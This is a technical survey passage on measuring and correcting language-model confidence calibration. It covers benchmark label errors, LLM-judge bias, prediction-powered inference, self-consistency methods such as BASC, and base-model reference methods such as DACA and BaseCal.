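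OpenAI then recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. Among the flagged tasks, AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 to be broken (27% of all public tasks), and human engineers, five per task, judged 249 to be (34%). These counts leave out any flawed tasks among the 445 that the filter passed. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a separate audit of the whole set, which estimated that 15–24% of the tasks are unsolvable.

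Some of these errors make models look better. The engineers said the main flaw in 9.4% of SWE-bench Pro tasks was that the tests check too little, while the agents said this of 4.1%. Such tests pass incomplete solutions, which makes an overconfident model look better calibrated than it is.

### Humanity's Last Exam before and after repair

Phan and colleagues audited two samples of 200 questions from Humanity's Last Exam and found an expert disagreement rate of 15.4%. For biology, chemistry and health questions, the rate was about 18%.

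Some disagreements can't be resolved. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) describes a metal fatigue question whose answer depends on the maximum number of load cycles assumed. The reference answer is based on ten million, but one million is equally standard, and a model that uses it gets no credit.

A larger audit, *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), covered all 2,500 questions. Experts checked each question's problem, answer and explanation, with sampled solutions from several models as additional evidence. The audit kept 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and marked 689 as uncertain. The share of original answers that were right could be higher than the 27% of questions kept unchanged, because some revisions changed only the explanation, which has no effect on scores, and a question needed positive evidence in its favour to count as verified.

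Among the mathematics and biology questions that failed the first check, reviewers could usually decide whether the answer was right, and they judged more than a third to be wrong. In physics, engineering and the humanities, they couldn't decide on about two thirds to three quarters of the answers. Formulas that require a known error rate don't help with these uncertain questions, because nobody knows the error rate.

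Zhai and colleagues then tested the same models on the text-only questions before and after the repairs. The last column covers only the questions where they had revised the problem or the answer.

| Model | Accuracy, all questions (%) | Calibration error, all questions (%) | Calibration error, revised questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39 → 47 | 40 → 32 | 59 → 27 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33 → 43 | 45 → 36 | 63 → 28 |
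| Gemini 3 Pro | 40 → 48 | 56 → 49 | 74 → 45 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25 → 36 | 56 → 46 | 70 → 28 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 20 → 29 | 73 → 63 | 83 → 47 |

Reviewers' corrections to Humanity's Last Exam removed between about two fifths and three fifths of the measured calibration error on the revised questions, and between an eighth and a fifth on the full set. Most of the overconfidence on the full set therefore did not come from the errors that reviewers fixed. Some of the rest may come from the questions marked as uncertain.

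The accuracy gains can also be used to estimate how common consequential errors were. GPT-5.2 gained 38 percentage points on the revised questions and 10 on the full set. If its accuracy on the other questions stayed the same, the revised questions made up about 26% of the full set. The figures for four of the other models give nearly the same result.

These gains may be smaller than they appear. Frontier models supplied solution attempts and proposed some repairs, so the new reference answers may lean toward the answers such models tend to give. After the repairs, GPT-5.2 scored 52% on the revised questions, compared with 43% on the full set. That gap could come from this bias or from how the benchmark was built.

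The benchmark keeps only questions that leading models fail, so a question with a wrong answer key nearly always gets through, however easy it is. If only 5% of the roughly 70,000 submissions had wrong keys, and models were marked wrong on all of them, about 3,500 of the 13,000 remaining questions, or 27%, would have had wrong keys. Human reviewers then had to find them. Label errors will be concentrated in any benchmark that keeps the questions models fail, and in any audit of the tasks a model failed.

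Zhai and colleagues compared models' confidence on the original and repaired versions of questions with faulty problem statements. Average confidence was 1.8 to 11.1 points higher after the repair, depending on the model. This difference is too small for low confidence to identify the flawed questions.

Even experts who look at the same evidence don't always agree on why an answer was marked wrong. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), physics PhD students reviewed 250 model answers that graders had rejected, including answers to physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam. They attributed each rejection to an error in the benchmark, the grader or the model. Two people reviewed 196 of the answers and agreed on 71%. Most of their disagreements were about whether the error was in the benchmark or the grader. In 22 cases (11%), they disagreed about whether the model was wrong.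 Because the students saw only rejected answers, they could not find wrong answers that the graders had accepted.

### When a language model supplies the labels

Expert labels are expensive, so many evaluations use an LLM judge, a language model that marks each answer as right or wrong. Some judges compare the answer with a reference answer. When no answer key exists, the judge usually receives only the question and the answer, and must rely on what it learned in training.

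The formula with q₀ and q₁ applies if the judge's mistakes are unrelated to those of the model under test. But language models share much of their training data, so a judge may accept exactly the false claims that the tested model makes with confidence.

Suppose a model gives 100 answers at 0.9 confidence, of which 60 are right. A judge accepts every right answer. On a mixture of answers from other models, it also accepts 20% of the wrong ones. If that rate holds here, it accepts 8 of the 40 wrong answers, the measured accuracy is 68%, and solving the formula gives the true value:

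(0.68 + 0.8 − 1)/(0.8 + 1 − 1) = 0.60

But if the judge makes the same mistakes as the model and accepts 30 of the 40 wrong answers, the measured accuracy is 90%. The model then looks perfectly calibrated even though it is overconfident by 30 points. The correction only lowers the estimate from 0.90 to 0.875, because q₀ came from other models' answers and is wrong for this one.

Correlated errors therefore hide overconfidence where it is worst. Using a judge from a different developer may reduce the overlap in errors, but measuring the reduction requires some reliable labels for the model's own answers. Zhai and colleagues were similarly cautious in their audit and did not count agreement between several strong models as proof that an answer was right.

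### Correcting many cheap labels with a few good ones

Prediction-powered inference is a statistical method that uses a small number of reliable labels to correct the average of a large number of proxy labels. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives the basic estimate as

estimated accuracy = (1/N) Σⱼ f(Xⱼ) + (1/n) Σᵢ (Yᵢ − f(Xᵢ))

The first sum runs over N answers that have only a proxy label f(Xⱼ), such as a judge's mark of 1 or 0. The second runs over n answers that also have a true label Yᵢ, and measures the proxy's average error.

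Suppose we have 5,000 answers with confidence near 0.9 that only a judge has marked, and 200 more, drawn at random from the same pool, that both the judge and human experts have marked.

1. The judge accepts 82% of the 5,000 answers.
2. Of the 200 answers, the judge accepts 166 and the experts accept 134. They disagree on 40: the judge alone accepts 36 and the experts alone accept 4.
3. The correction is (134 − 166)/200 = −0.16.
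4. The estimated accuracy is 0.82 − 0.16 = 0.66, so the model is overconfident by about 24 points. The judge's marks alone would have put the gap at 8 points.

The experts' labels alone give an estimate of 134/200 = 0.67, with a standard error of 0.033. The combined estimate has a standard error of 0.030, about what 245 expert labels would give. The improvement is small because this judge is often wrong. If the judge and the experts disagreed on only 10 of the 200 answers, with the judge accepting and the experts rejecting 9 of those 10, the standard error would be 0.017, about what 610 expert labels would give.

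To keep a bad judge from making the estimate worse, *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) multiplies the proxy by a weight λ wherever it appears in the formula. Setting λ = 1 gives the estimate above, and λ = 0 gives the average of the true labels alone. The estimate stays unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the proxy is biased, and a well-chosen λ makes its variance no larger than that of the average of the true labels. In the example with 40 disagreements, the best λ is about 0.64, which lowers the standard error from 0.030 to 0.028.

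This method also works when errors are correlated, because it measures the judge's mistakes on the model's own answers. With the judge that accepted 30 of 40 wrong answers, the correction would average −0.30 and lower the measured 90% to the true 60%. Skipping the correction is risky even with a good proxy. In experiments on two datasets, *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (2026) found that treating a proxy's predictions as labels gave biased estimates and larger errors than its own corrected estimate.

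All of this holds only if the labelled answers are a random sample of the answers being evaluated. Suppose the experts in the example chose answers they could check quickly, and the judge overestimated accuracy by only 4 points on those. The estimate would be 0.78 instead of 0.66, and its small standard error would make it look reliable. OpenAI's 138 audited tasks could not serve as the labelled sample for SWE-bench Verified because they were not a random sample of it.

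The sample that experts check can favor doubtful answers, as long as every answer has a known, nonzero chance of selection and each difference Yᵢ − f(Xᵢ) is weighted in inverse proportion to that chance. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* describes methods of this kind that use the proxy's uncertainty to decide what to label. The experts' labels also have to be right. If the experts reject 15% of right answers, the method will reproduce that error.

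Recent papers on the method mostly estimate averages such as accuracy. *Calibeating Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) uses calibration as a step towards estimating an average. It adjusts the proxy with the labelled sample, for example by isotonic regression, and then averages the adjusted values over all answers. *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research* (2026) handles many related tasks with only a few labels each, by learning from all of them together how the proxy relates to the truth. It proves that this improves on the weighted estimate only if the relationship is nonlinear. Confidence groups could replace tasks in this approach, though the paper doesn't test this.

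The basic method is easy to apply to calibration when the measure is an average. The estimate of overconfidence is the average confidence minus the estimated accuracy, as in the example. For the Brier score, the proxy is (pᵢ − yᵢ)² with the judge's mark in place of yᵢ, and the method corrects it in the same way.

ECE is harder to estimate because it adds up absolute gaps between confidence and accuracy. The method can estimate the accuracy of each confidence group, but the remaining noise still raises the total. In one example, the 200 expert labels are spread over ten groups, each with 500 judge-only answers, and the better judge's error rates apply in every group. With expert labels alone, a perfectly calibrated model would have an estimated ECE of about 0.07. Adding the judge's labels would reduce this to about 0.04, roughly the same as with 600 expert labels.

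## Using agreement between a model's answers in place of labels

We can measure how often a model's answers to the same question agree without knowing which answer is right. Agreement can indicate correctness because a question usually has one right answer and many wrong ones, so mistakes tend to scatter. An answer's self-consistency is the fraction of the time the model gives it. Suppose a model gives the right answer 60% of the time and spreads the other 40% evenly over eight wrong answers. The right answer then has a self-consistency of 0.6, and each wrong answer has 0.05. But mistakes can also concentrate on one answer. If the other 40% all goes to a single wrong answer, its self-consistency is 0.4, and if a model gives the same wrong answer 90% of the time, that answer's self-consistency is 0.9.

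Scattered mistakes explain why agreement ranks right answers above wrong ones, but not why 70% agreement should mean 70% accuracy. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) offers a reason that applies to base models. Pre-training rewards a model for assigning high probability to the text that actually follows. If the answers to which a model gave 70% of its probability, counting every phrasing, were right only 60% of the time, shifting some probability away from them would improve its predictions. This change is simple enough that training should already have made it.

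The argument requires that the model can predict, before it writes the first word, how likely it is to end up at each answer. That is plausible for a short factual answer, but much less so when the answer depends on a page of reasoning the model hasn't written yet. Only one of the argument's three steps has a full proof, but the experiments are consistent with the argument. Across Qwen, Gemini, Mistral and Llama models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, base models were reliably calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, but not when they reasoned step by step. Post-trained models were not reliably calibrated with any style of answer.

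The theory therefore gives no assurance about post-trained models. Whether their agreement matches their accuracy has to be measured.

### What repeated sampling costs

If an answer's true self-consistency is S, an estimate of S from n further answers has a standard error of √(S(1 − S)/n). With S = 0.7, ten further answers give a standard error of 0.14, and reducing it to 0.05 takes 84 answers. In experiments by Zollo and colleagues, the reasoning model Qwen3-8B wrote an average of 1,741 tokens per response to general questions. At that length, ten further answers would require more than 17,000 additional tokens per question.

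*On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) measured the effect of extra samples using a version of the Brier score that concerns a model's capability on a question instead of a single response. For Qwen3-8B, increasing the number of samples from 5 to 20 lowered the score by 7% to 25% in all seven comparisons, but took four times as much compute.

Semantic entropy is a related measure of how varied a model's answers to a question are, and it also needs several samples. It groups the sampled answers by meaning and computes −Σ p log p over the groups, where p is the share of answers in each. Ten answers with the same meaning give zero, and a split of 7, 2 and 1 gives 0.80. Semantic entropy isn't a probability, so it has to be converted before it can serve as confidence.

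### One extra answer per question

Zollo and colleagues' method, Binary Agreement for Self-consistency Calibration (BASC), does all its repeated sampling in advance and needs only two answers per question. The ICML 2026 conference lists an earlier version, *Unsupervised Confidence Calibration for Reasoning LLMs from a Single Generation*, which derived a self-consistency target from offline sampling and trained a predictor on it. The latest version avoids estimating self-consistency for any individual question:

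1. Collect unlabelled questions of the kind the model will face.
2. Have the model answer each question once, then answer it again independently.
3. Record B = 1 if the two answers agree and B = 0 if they don't. For mathematics, the answers must match exactly. For general questions, a small language model checks whether each answer implies the other.
4. Compute a score U for the first answer, using only the question and that answer. The simplest choice is the average token probability.
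5. Fit isotonic regression to the pairs (U, B). This is the procedure from the first section, with **agreement in place of the correctness labels**.
6. For a new question, generate one answer, compute its score and look up the fitted value. That value is the confidence.

Step 4 can use a learned score instead. Zollo and colleagues trained a logistic regression on half of the questions to predict agreement from the model's hidden state, the internal numbers it has computed by the end of its answer. They used the other half for step 5. When the model's hidden state isn't available, the regression can use the hidden state of another model that has read the question and answer.

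A single value of B is very noisy. An answer with a self-consistency of 0.7 gets a 1 or a 0, never a 0.7. Pooling solves this. Given a particular question and first answer, the second answer agrees with probability S, so the average of B over many repetitions would be S. The score U depends only on the question and the first answer, so averaging over all the answers with the same score gives

E[B | U] = E[S | U]

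where E[B | U] is the average of B among answers with score U. Isotonic regression only has to learn this average, and 0s and 1s are enough for that.

Suppose 300 answers have about the same score. A hundred of them have a self-consistency of 1, another hundred 0.7, and the rest 0.4, for an average of 0.7. One further answer to each question would produce about 100 + 70 + 40 = 210 agreements, or 70%, with a standard error below 0.03. This takes 600 responses in total, whereas measuring each answer's self-consistency to within about 0.05 would take tens of thousands. However, all 300 answers receive a confidence of 0.7, and only a better score could distinguish the more consistent answers from the less consistent ones.

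Self-consistency also depends on the sampling temperature, because lower temperatures generally make answers more alike. Zollo and colleagues tested two models, sampling the second answer at temperatures of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and saw little difference in calibration.

### Results on 36 combinations of model and task

Zollo and colleagues tested BASC on the same 36 combinations of model and question set that they used to plot ECE against accuracy. The nine reasoning models come from the Qwen, Nemotron and DeepSeek families, and two of the five question sets cover mathematics. Each combination used 400 questions for calibration and 600 for testing. The table gives averages over the combinations.

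| Method | ECE | Brier score | AUROC | ECE, mathematics | ECE, general questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.197 | 0.222 | 0.655 | 0.102 | 0.293 |
| Verbalized confidence | 0.268 | 0.281 | 0.635 | 0.135 | 0.401 |
| BASC on token probabilities | 0.069 | 0.167 | 0.647 | 0.045 | 0.094 |
| BASC, learned score, 2 answers per question | 0.083 | 0.162 | 0.685 | 0.046 | 0.119 |
| BASC, learned score, 5 answers per training question | 0.084 | 0.159 | 0.708 | 0.045 | 0.123 |
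| Self-consistency from 100 samples of each test question | 0.090 | 0.125 | 0.836 | 0.037 | 0.144 |
| Same procedure with correctness labels | 0.051 | 0.147 | 0.732 | 0.038 | 0.064 |

BASC cut the ECE of token probabilities by more than half without using any labels, and most of the remaining gap to the labelled version was on general questions. Applying BASC to token probabilities left AUROC at about 0.65, since isotonic regression can't reorder answers. The learned score improved the ranking somewhat, but using 100 samples per question improved it far more, to an AUROC of 0.836.

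All three versions of BASC have a lower ECE than the 100-sample estimate of self-consistency, which two of them learn to predict. BASC assigns similar confidence to many answers with different self-consistency, so overconfidence on some can cancel underconfidence on others. This can lower ECE even though BASC doesn't estimate agreement more accurately than direct sampling. Direct sampling does clearly better on the Brier score, which also rewards separating right answers from wrong ones.

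Without the separate calibration step, the learned score had about twice the ECE, even though it could train on all 400 questions. With 800 responses in total, BASC was also better calibrated than two methods that estimated agreement for each question and used ten times as many responses.

These are small models, and the questions all have known answers. Accuracy was often low on the general questions (Qwen3-14B got 46% right on one set), so the results cover questions that are difficult for these models. They are much weaker evidence about expert questions that a frontier model gets wrong.

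Another test used calibration questions from one source and test questions from another: different languages, the other mathematics set, or a different set of general questions.

| ECE after a change of questions | Languages | Mathematics | General questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.135 | 0.101 | 0.290 |
| Verbalized confidence | 0.175 | 0.135 | 0.398 |
| BASC on token probabilities | 0.081 | 0.140 | 0.180 |
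| BASC, learned score, 2 answers per question | 0.076 | 0.095 | 0.157 |
| Self-consistency from 100 samples | 0.045 | 0.035 | 0.141 |

When the mathematics set changed, BASC on token probabilities did worse than the raw probabilities, and the learned score did barely better. The relationship between token probability and agreement apparently differs between the two sets. Sampling each test question directly avoids this problem because it doesn't require that relationship to transfer.

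This weakness is less serious than in a labelled method, because a developer who expects hard questions can collect some and have the model answer each one twice, without anyone knowing the correct answers. But that only corrects for a change in how the score relates to agreement. If agreement is a worse guide to correctness on hard questions, the developer can't detect this from new pairs of answers.

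### What the guarantee covers

Let Z be 1 if an answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let C be the confidence that BASC assigns. Zollo and colleagues split the calibration error at each confidence level into two parts:

|E[Z | C] − C| ≤ |E[S | C] − C| + |E[Z − S | C]|

The left side is the gap between accuracy and confidence. The first term on the right is the gap between self-consistency and confidence. By the worst-case result of Rossellini and colleagues from the first section, this term shrinks toward zero, on average over answers, as the number of calibration questions grows. This holds for any fixed score, even a useless one, as long as the calibration questions come from the same source as the test questions and step 5 uses no questions from the score's training.

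The second term is the average difference between correctness and self-consistency at that confidence level. No theorem bounds it, and adding unlabelled questions doesn't reduce it.

The guarantee on the first term is also weak in practice. The bound is proportional to n^(−1/6) × √(log n), which is about 0.90 for 400 questions, before multiplying by an unspecified constant. An error of 0.90 would be unacceptably large, so the evidence that BASC works with a few hundred questions comes from the experiments.

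The following invented example has no sampling error at all. A model answers 100 questions, and every answer has a self-consistency of 0.9.

| | Questions | Self-consistency | Accuracy | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | 80 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 72 |
| Questions with a tempting mistake | 20 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 2 |
| All questions | 100 | 0.9 | 0.74 | 74 |

BASC gives every answer a confidence of 0.9. The first term is zero because confidence matches self-consistency. The second term is |0.74 − 0.9| = 0.16, so the model is overconfident by 16 percentage points. On the 20 tempting questions alone, it is overconfident by 80 points. On a harder test with equal numbers of both kinds of question, accuracy would be 0.5 and confidence would still be 0.9.

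Comparing pairs of this model's answers can't reveal the problem, because the agreement rate is 90% in both groups. The size of the error depends on how many such questions there are.

### Mistakes that a model repeats

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, counted self-consistent mistakes in nine Qwen and Llama models from 2024, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Each model first gave its most probable answer to a trivia or science question, then answered it 15 more times with random sampling. A wrong first answer counted as self-consistent if the other 15 answers all meant the same thing.

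Larger models made far fewer inconsistent mistakes but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more, so self-consistent mistakes made up a larger share of the total. If this pattern continues in newer models, checking for agreement will miss a larger fraction of their errors, although they will make fewer errors overall.

The study also tested how well semantic entropy separates mistakes from right answers in four models. Its AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92 for inconsistent mistakes, but between 0.36 and 0.54 for self-consistent mistakes, which is no better than chance. The low scores are almost inevitable, because the test selected mistakes with complete agreement and no right answer can show more agreement than that. The decline in other signals from the same model is more informative. For example, the AUROC of P(True) fell from 0.67–0.85 on inconsistent mistakes to 0.53–0.75 on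 self-consistent ones.

A majority vote used as a training reward would have the same blind spot, since it rewards a mistake that the model usually makes.

### Whether other models make the same mistakes

A different model might not give the same wrong answer. Of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent mistake, Llama-3.1-70B made the same mistake just as consistently on only 9.6%. That is encouraging, but Llama-3.1-70B is five times as large, and the criterion is so strict that it excludes questions on which the second model repeated the mistake in 14 of 15 samples.

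Much larger comparisons found more overlap. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong option when both got a question wrong. On a leaderboard with 71 models, this happened 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. On another, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, it was 42% compared with 13%. The overlap was greater between models from the same company, and between more accurate models even when their companies and architectures differed.

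The comparison with random choice overstates how alike the models are, because some wrong options are more tempting than others to almost anyone. Wrong answer keys also add to the overlap. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam, that all 37 of its models got wrong. On seven of those questions, at least 36 models chose the same option, and in some of these cases the exam itself was flawed.

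There is less evidence about confident mistakes. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with several Claude models on 46 questions from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model gave the same wrong answer, each tended to repeat it, with average agreement of about 0.85 and 0.78 in one comparison. But that comparison had only 12 shared mistakes, not significantly more than the models' general preferences for certain options would produce.

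Overlap limits how much extra models can add. If the errors of n models have an average pairwise correlation of ρ, their average carries about as much information as this many independent models:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found a correlation of 0.21 among ten LLM judges. At that correlation, ten judges are equivalent to 10/(1 + 9 × 0.21), or about 3.5, independent judges, which matches their estimate. The dependence was stronger among the accurate frontier judges they tested, including those from different providers.

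*LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) reports higher correlations for models that solve problems themselves: 0.68 between repeated answers from one model, 0.52 between models of the same family and 0.47 between models of different families. By the formula, four answers from one model count as about 1.3 independent answers, and four from models of different families count as about 1.7. Even an unlimited number of answers would count as only 1/ρ independent answers, or about 1.5 for one model and 2.1 for different families.

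### Whether agreement with other models repairs the failure

The most direct test is whether other models disagree when one model is consistently wrong. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues, 2026) compared ten answers from one model with two answers from each of five models, also ten in total. The models had 7 to 9 billion parameters, and another language model judged whether the answers were correct.

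Among the 5% of answers with the highest self-consistency, other models disagreed clearly more with the wrong answers than with the correct ones. Over all answers, cross-model disagreement had a higher average AUROC than self-consistency on each of the ten main tasks. The gain was as high as 0.15 on questions that require combining facts, but small on grade-school mathematics. On a set of short factual questions, AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o, but only from 0.53 to a still poor 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Disagreement was least useful for summaries, where two models can write different texts that are both good.

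A variant that takes less compute uses the second model to score the first model's answer instead of generating its own. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) measures how improbable the words of the answer are under the second model. This measure also predicted correctness better than the first model's own uncertainty on trivia, mathematics and a multiple-choice exam.

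Liu's results are less favourable for cross-model agreement. On 30 competition mathematics problems, a panel of different models was 12.5 to 16.7 percentage points more accurate than repeated sampling of one model. But the panel's level of agreement was worse at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones, with an AUROC 0.10 to 0.13 lower. Hamidieh and colleagues use other models to check one model's answer, while Liu measures confidence in the answer the panel itself picks. Cross-model agreement may therefore be better for checking one model's answer than for estimating confidence in a panel's answer.

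Even when models agree completely, their accuracy depends on the subject. When Liu's four models were unanimous, they were right 99.5% of the time on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, but 77% on GPQA and 70% on MMLU-Pro. The GPQA result should be treated with caution. It comes from about 26 unanimous answers, 6 of them marked wrong, and Liu found that 2 of those 6 were right answers in an unexpected format. The panel's majority answer was also right on only 37% of GPQA, and the paper describes the grading as multiple choice but lists free-form answers among the errors.

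Liu's model of the panel helps explain the ceiling. Suppose four models each answer half of the questions correctly. If their errors were independent, all four would be wrong on 6% of questions. With an error correlation of 0.47, Liu's formula gives 26%. If each wrong model then has an 80% chance of giving the same popular wrong answer, the panel agrees on a wrong answer for 0.8⁴ × 26%, or about 11%, of all questions. Estimating accuracy, correlation and the popularity of the wrong answer still requires labelled questions, though Liu suggests a few hundred are enough.

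A second model can also provide the second answer in BASC. The derivation of E[B | U] = E[S | U] holds for any fixed source of second answers if S becomes the probability that this source agrees, although Zollo and colleagues didn't test a different model. The guarantee would then cover agreement with the second model. Whether that is closer to accuracy depends on two rates: h, how often the second model gives the same answer when the first is right, and r, how often it does so when the first is wrong. If the first model's accuracy is a,

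average confidence = a × h + (1 − a) × r

In the example with 74 right answers out of 100, some possible values are:

| Source of the second answer | h | r | Average confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same model | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| A model with many of the same mistakes | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| A model with some of the same mistakes | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| A model with few of the same mistakes | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
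| A weaker model with some of the same mistakes | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.52 | 0.74 |

In the third row, the average confidence is right only because the second model's failures to confirm right answers happen to offset its repetitions of wrong ones. A weaker second model turns overconfidence into underconfidence. On hard questions, h is likely to fall because the second model is less accurate on them too, and the leaderboard results suggest that r is substantial between accurate models. Agreement with another model can expose mistakes that self-consistency misses, but converting it into calibrated confidence requires at least a few correctness labels to measure the combined effect of h and r on the questions being asked.

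## Using the base model as a reference for confidence

A base model is often better calibrated than the post-trained model built from it, at least when confidence comes from token probabilities. Anyone with access to both models can compare their probabilities on unlabelled questions, so adjusting the post-trained model's confidence toward the base model's might restore calibration without any correctness labels. The main complication is that the two models sometimes choose different answers, and the base model's confidence in its own answer may not be appropriate for the post-trained model's answer.

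### Matching the two models' probabilities

Luo and colleagues worked mainly with multiple-choice questions and started from temperature scaling. In place of correctness labels, they use the base model's probabilities, and pick the temperature T that minimizes the average over unlabelled questions of

Σᵢ pᵢ × log(pᵢ / qᵢ(T))

where pᵢ is the base model's probability for option i and qᵢ(T) is the post-trained model's probability for it at temperature T. This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. If the base model gives option A a probability of 0.7, the fit treats the question roughly like 100 labelled copies, 70 of which have A as the correct answer. If the base model's probabilities were right for every question, matching them would be as good as having a large number of labels.

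In practice, this made post-trained models clearly underconfident. The following invented example shows one reason.

| | Share of questions | Base model right | Base model's confidence | Post-trained model right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Different answers | 20% | 30% | 30% | 50% |
| All questions | 100% | 70% | 70% | 74% |

The base model is perfectly calibrated here. If the post-trained model copies the base model's confidence on every question, its average confidence is 70%, but 74% of its answers are right. The 4-point gap comes entirely from the questions on which the models differ: 0.2 × (0.5 − 0.3) = 0.04. Post-training made the model more accurate on those questions, and the base model's confidence doesn't reflect the improvement.

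Luo and colleagues state this as a proposition, but their printed formula appears to count the disagreement rate twice. It multiplies that rate by the difference in accuracy averaged over all questions, which already reflects the rate because questions with the same answer add zero. In the example, the average is already 0.04, and multiplying it by 0.2 again gives 0.008. The formula works if the average covers only the questions on which the models differ. Even then, it gives the gap between average confidence and average accuracy, and ECE can be larger because gaps in opposite directions don't cancel in it. The method never uses the formula, so this doesn't affect it.

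Temperature scaling can't change which option is most probable, which causes a further problem when the two models disagree. Suppose a question has two options, and the base model assigns 70% to A while the post-trained model assigns more than 50% to B. The post-trained model will still assign more than 50% to B at any finite temperature, so the closest it can get to the base model is an even split, at infinite temperature. Such questions push the fitted temperature up, and because the same temperature applies to every question, confidence also falls where the models agree.

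Luo and colleagues claim that the best temperature T for a question with k options is infinite whenever the base model gives the post-trained model's choice a probability below 1/k. This is true for two options but not in general. For example, if the post-trained model's raw scores are 3, 2, 0 and 0 and the base model's probabilities are 0.20, 0.70, 0.05 and 0.05, the best T is about 2.2. Their experiments do show that disagreement between the models pushes T up. When they fitted T for Yi-1.5-9B-Chat using only questions where the two models chose different answers, it kept rising to a very high value.

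### Fitting only where the models agree

Disagreement-Aware Confidence Alignment (DACA) drops those questions from the fit:

1. Collect unlabelled multiple-choice questions.
2. Record both models' probabilities for every option.
3. **Discard the questions on which the two models prefer different options.**
4. Find the T that brings the post-trained model's probabilities closest to the base model's on the remaining questions.
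5. Apply that T to all of the post-trained model's answers, including those the base model would not have chosen.

Luo and colleagues tested this on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, and on MedMCQA, a set of medical questions. They fitted a separate temperature for each MMLU subject and averaged the results.

| Model and questions | ECE before (%) | ECE with DACA (%) | ECE with labelled temperature scaling (%) |
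|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B-Instruct, MMLU | 23.68 | 8.60 | 9.75 |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct, MMLU | 12.87 | 7.84 | 8.36 |
| Yi-1.5-34B-Chat, MMLU | 16.20 | 9.47 | 8.59 |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct, MedMCQA | 19.81 | 3.46 | 3.64 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, MedMCQA | 21.81 | 3.94 | 4.11 |
| GPT-4o, MedMCQA | 21.23 | 6.99 | not given |

DACA beat labelled scaling for Gemma even though it uses no labels. This may be because labelled scaling had only a small set of questions per subject, and because a single correct option is a noisier target than a full set of probabilities. Across all eleven models with MMLU results, labelled scaling did slightly better on seven and DACA on four, and the two never differed by more than 1.2 percentage points.

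The MMLU errors are also probably overestimates. The test has about 246 questions per subject on average, so sampling error alone could give a perfectly calibrated model an ECE of several percentage points. This may be why both methods have ECEs near 8 or 9% on MMLU but below 5% for the two large open models on MedMCQA.

OpenAI has not published a base model for GPT-4o, so Luo and colleagues used small public base models from other developers. Gemma-3-12B gave the result in the table, and Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B gave 7.98% and 7.82%. The reference therefore doesn't have to be the post-trained model's own base model, although DACA still needs the post-trained model's option probabilities.

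DACA did less well on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. ECE fell for all six models, but for four of them it remained between 11% and 25%. For the other two it fell to about 5% and 6%, but their Brier scores were 0.252 and 0.253, no better than assigning every answer a confidence of 0.5, so their confidence hardly distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

### Scoring the answer with the base model

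DACA is hard to apply to free-form answers, because two models rarely write exactly the same words. BaseCal, from Tan and colleagues, doesn't need them to. Its simpler version, BaseCal-ReEval, uses as confidence the average probability that the base model gives the tokens of the post-trained model's answer:

confidence = (1/L) Σₜ P_base(token t | question and earlier tokens)

where L is the number of tokens. The base model only has to read the answer, which takes one extra pass, and the answer itself doesn't change.

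The table gives ECEs for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. SQuAD is a reading-comprehension dataset, but the prompt has no slot for the passages, so the model apparently answered from memory.

| Source of confidence | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | SQuAD | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own token probabilities | 0.173 | 0.453 | 0.526 | 0.107 |
| Verbalized confidence | 0.177 | 0.269 | 0.360 | 0.201 |
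| BaseCal-ReEval | 0.031 | 0.246 | 0.296 | 0.038 |
| BaseCal-Proj (described below) | 0.039 | 0.249 | 0.313 | 0.034 |
| Labelled temperature scaling | 0.023 | 0.046 | 0.091 | 0.031 |

On TriviaQA and MMLU, the base model's probabilities do nearly as well as temperature scaling with labels. On Natural Questions and SQuAD, they remove a little under half of the error, and the remaining error would still be serious overconfidence. On Natural Questions, ReEval is only slightly better than asking the model for its confidence.

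Labelled temperature scaling reaches 0.046 on Natural Questions by adjusting a single number, so much of the remaining error there must be general overconfidence. The base model shares this overconfidence, so comparing the two models can't reveal it. However, the labelled method had thousands of answers to learn from, which a developer working on expert questions would not have.

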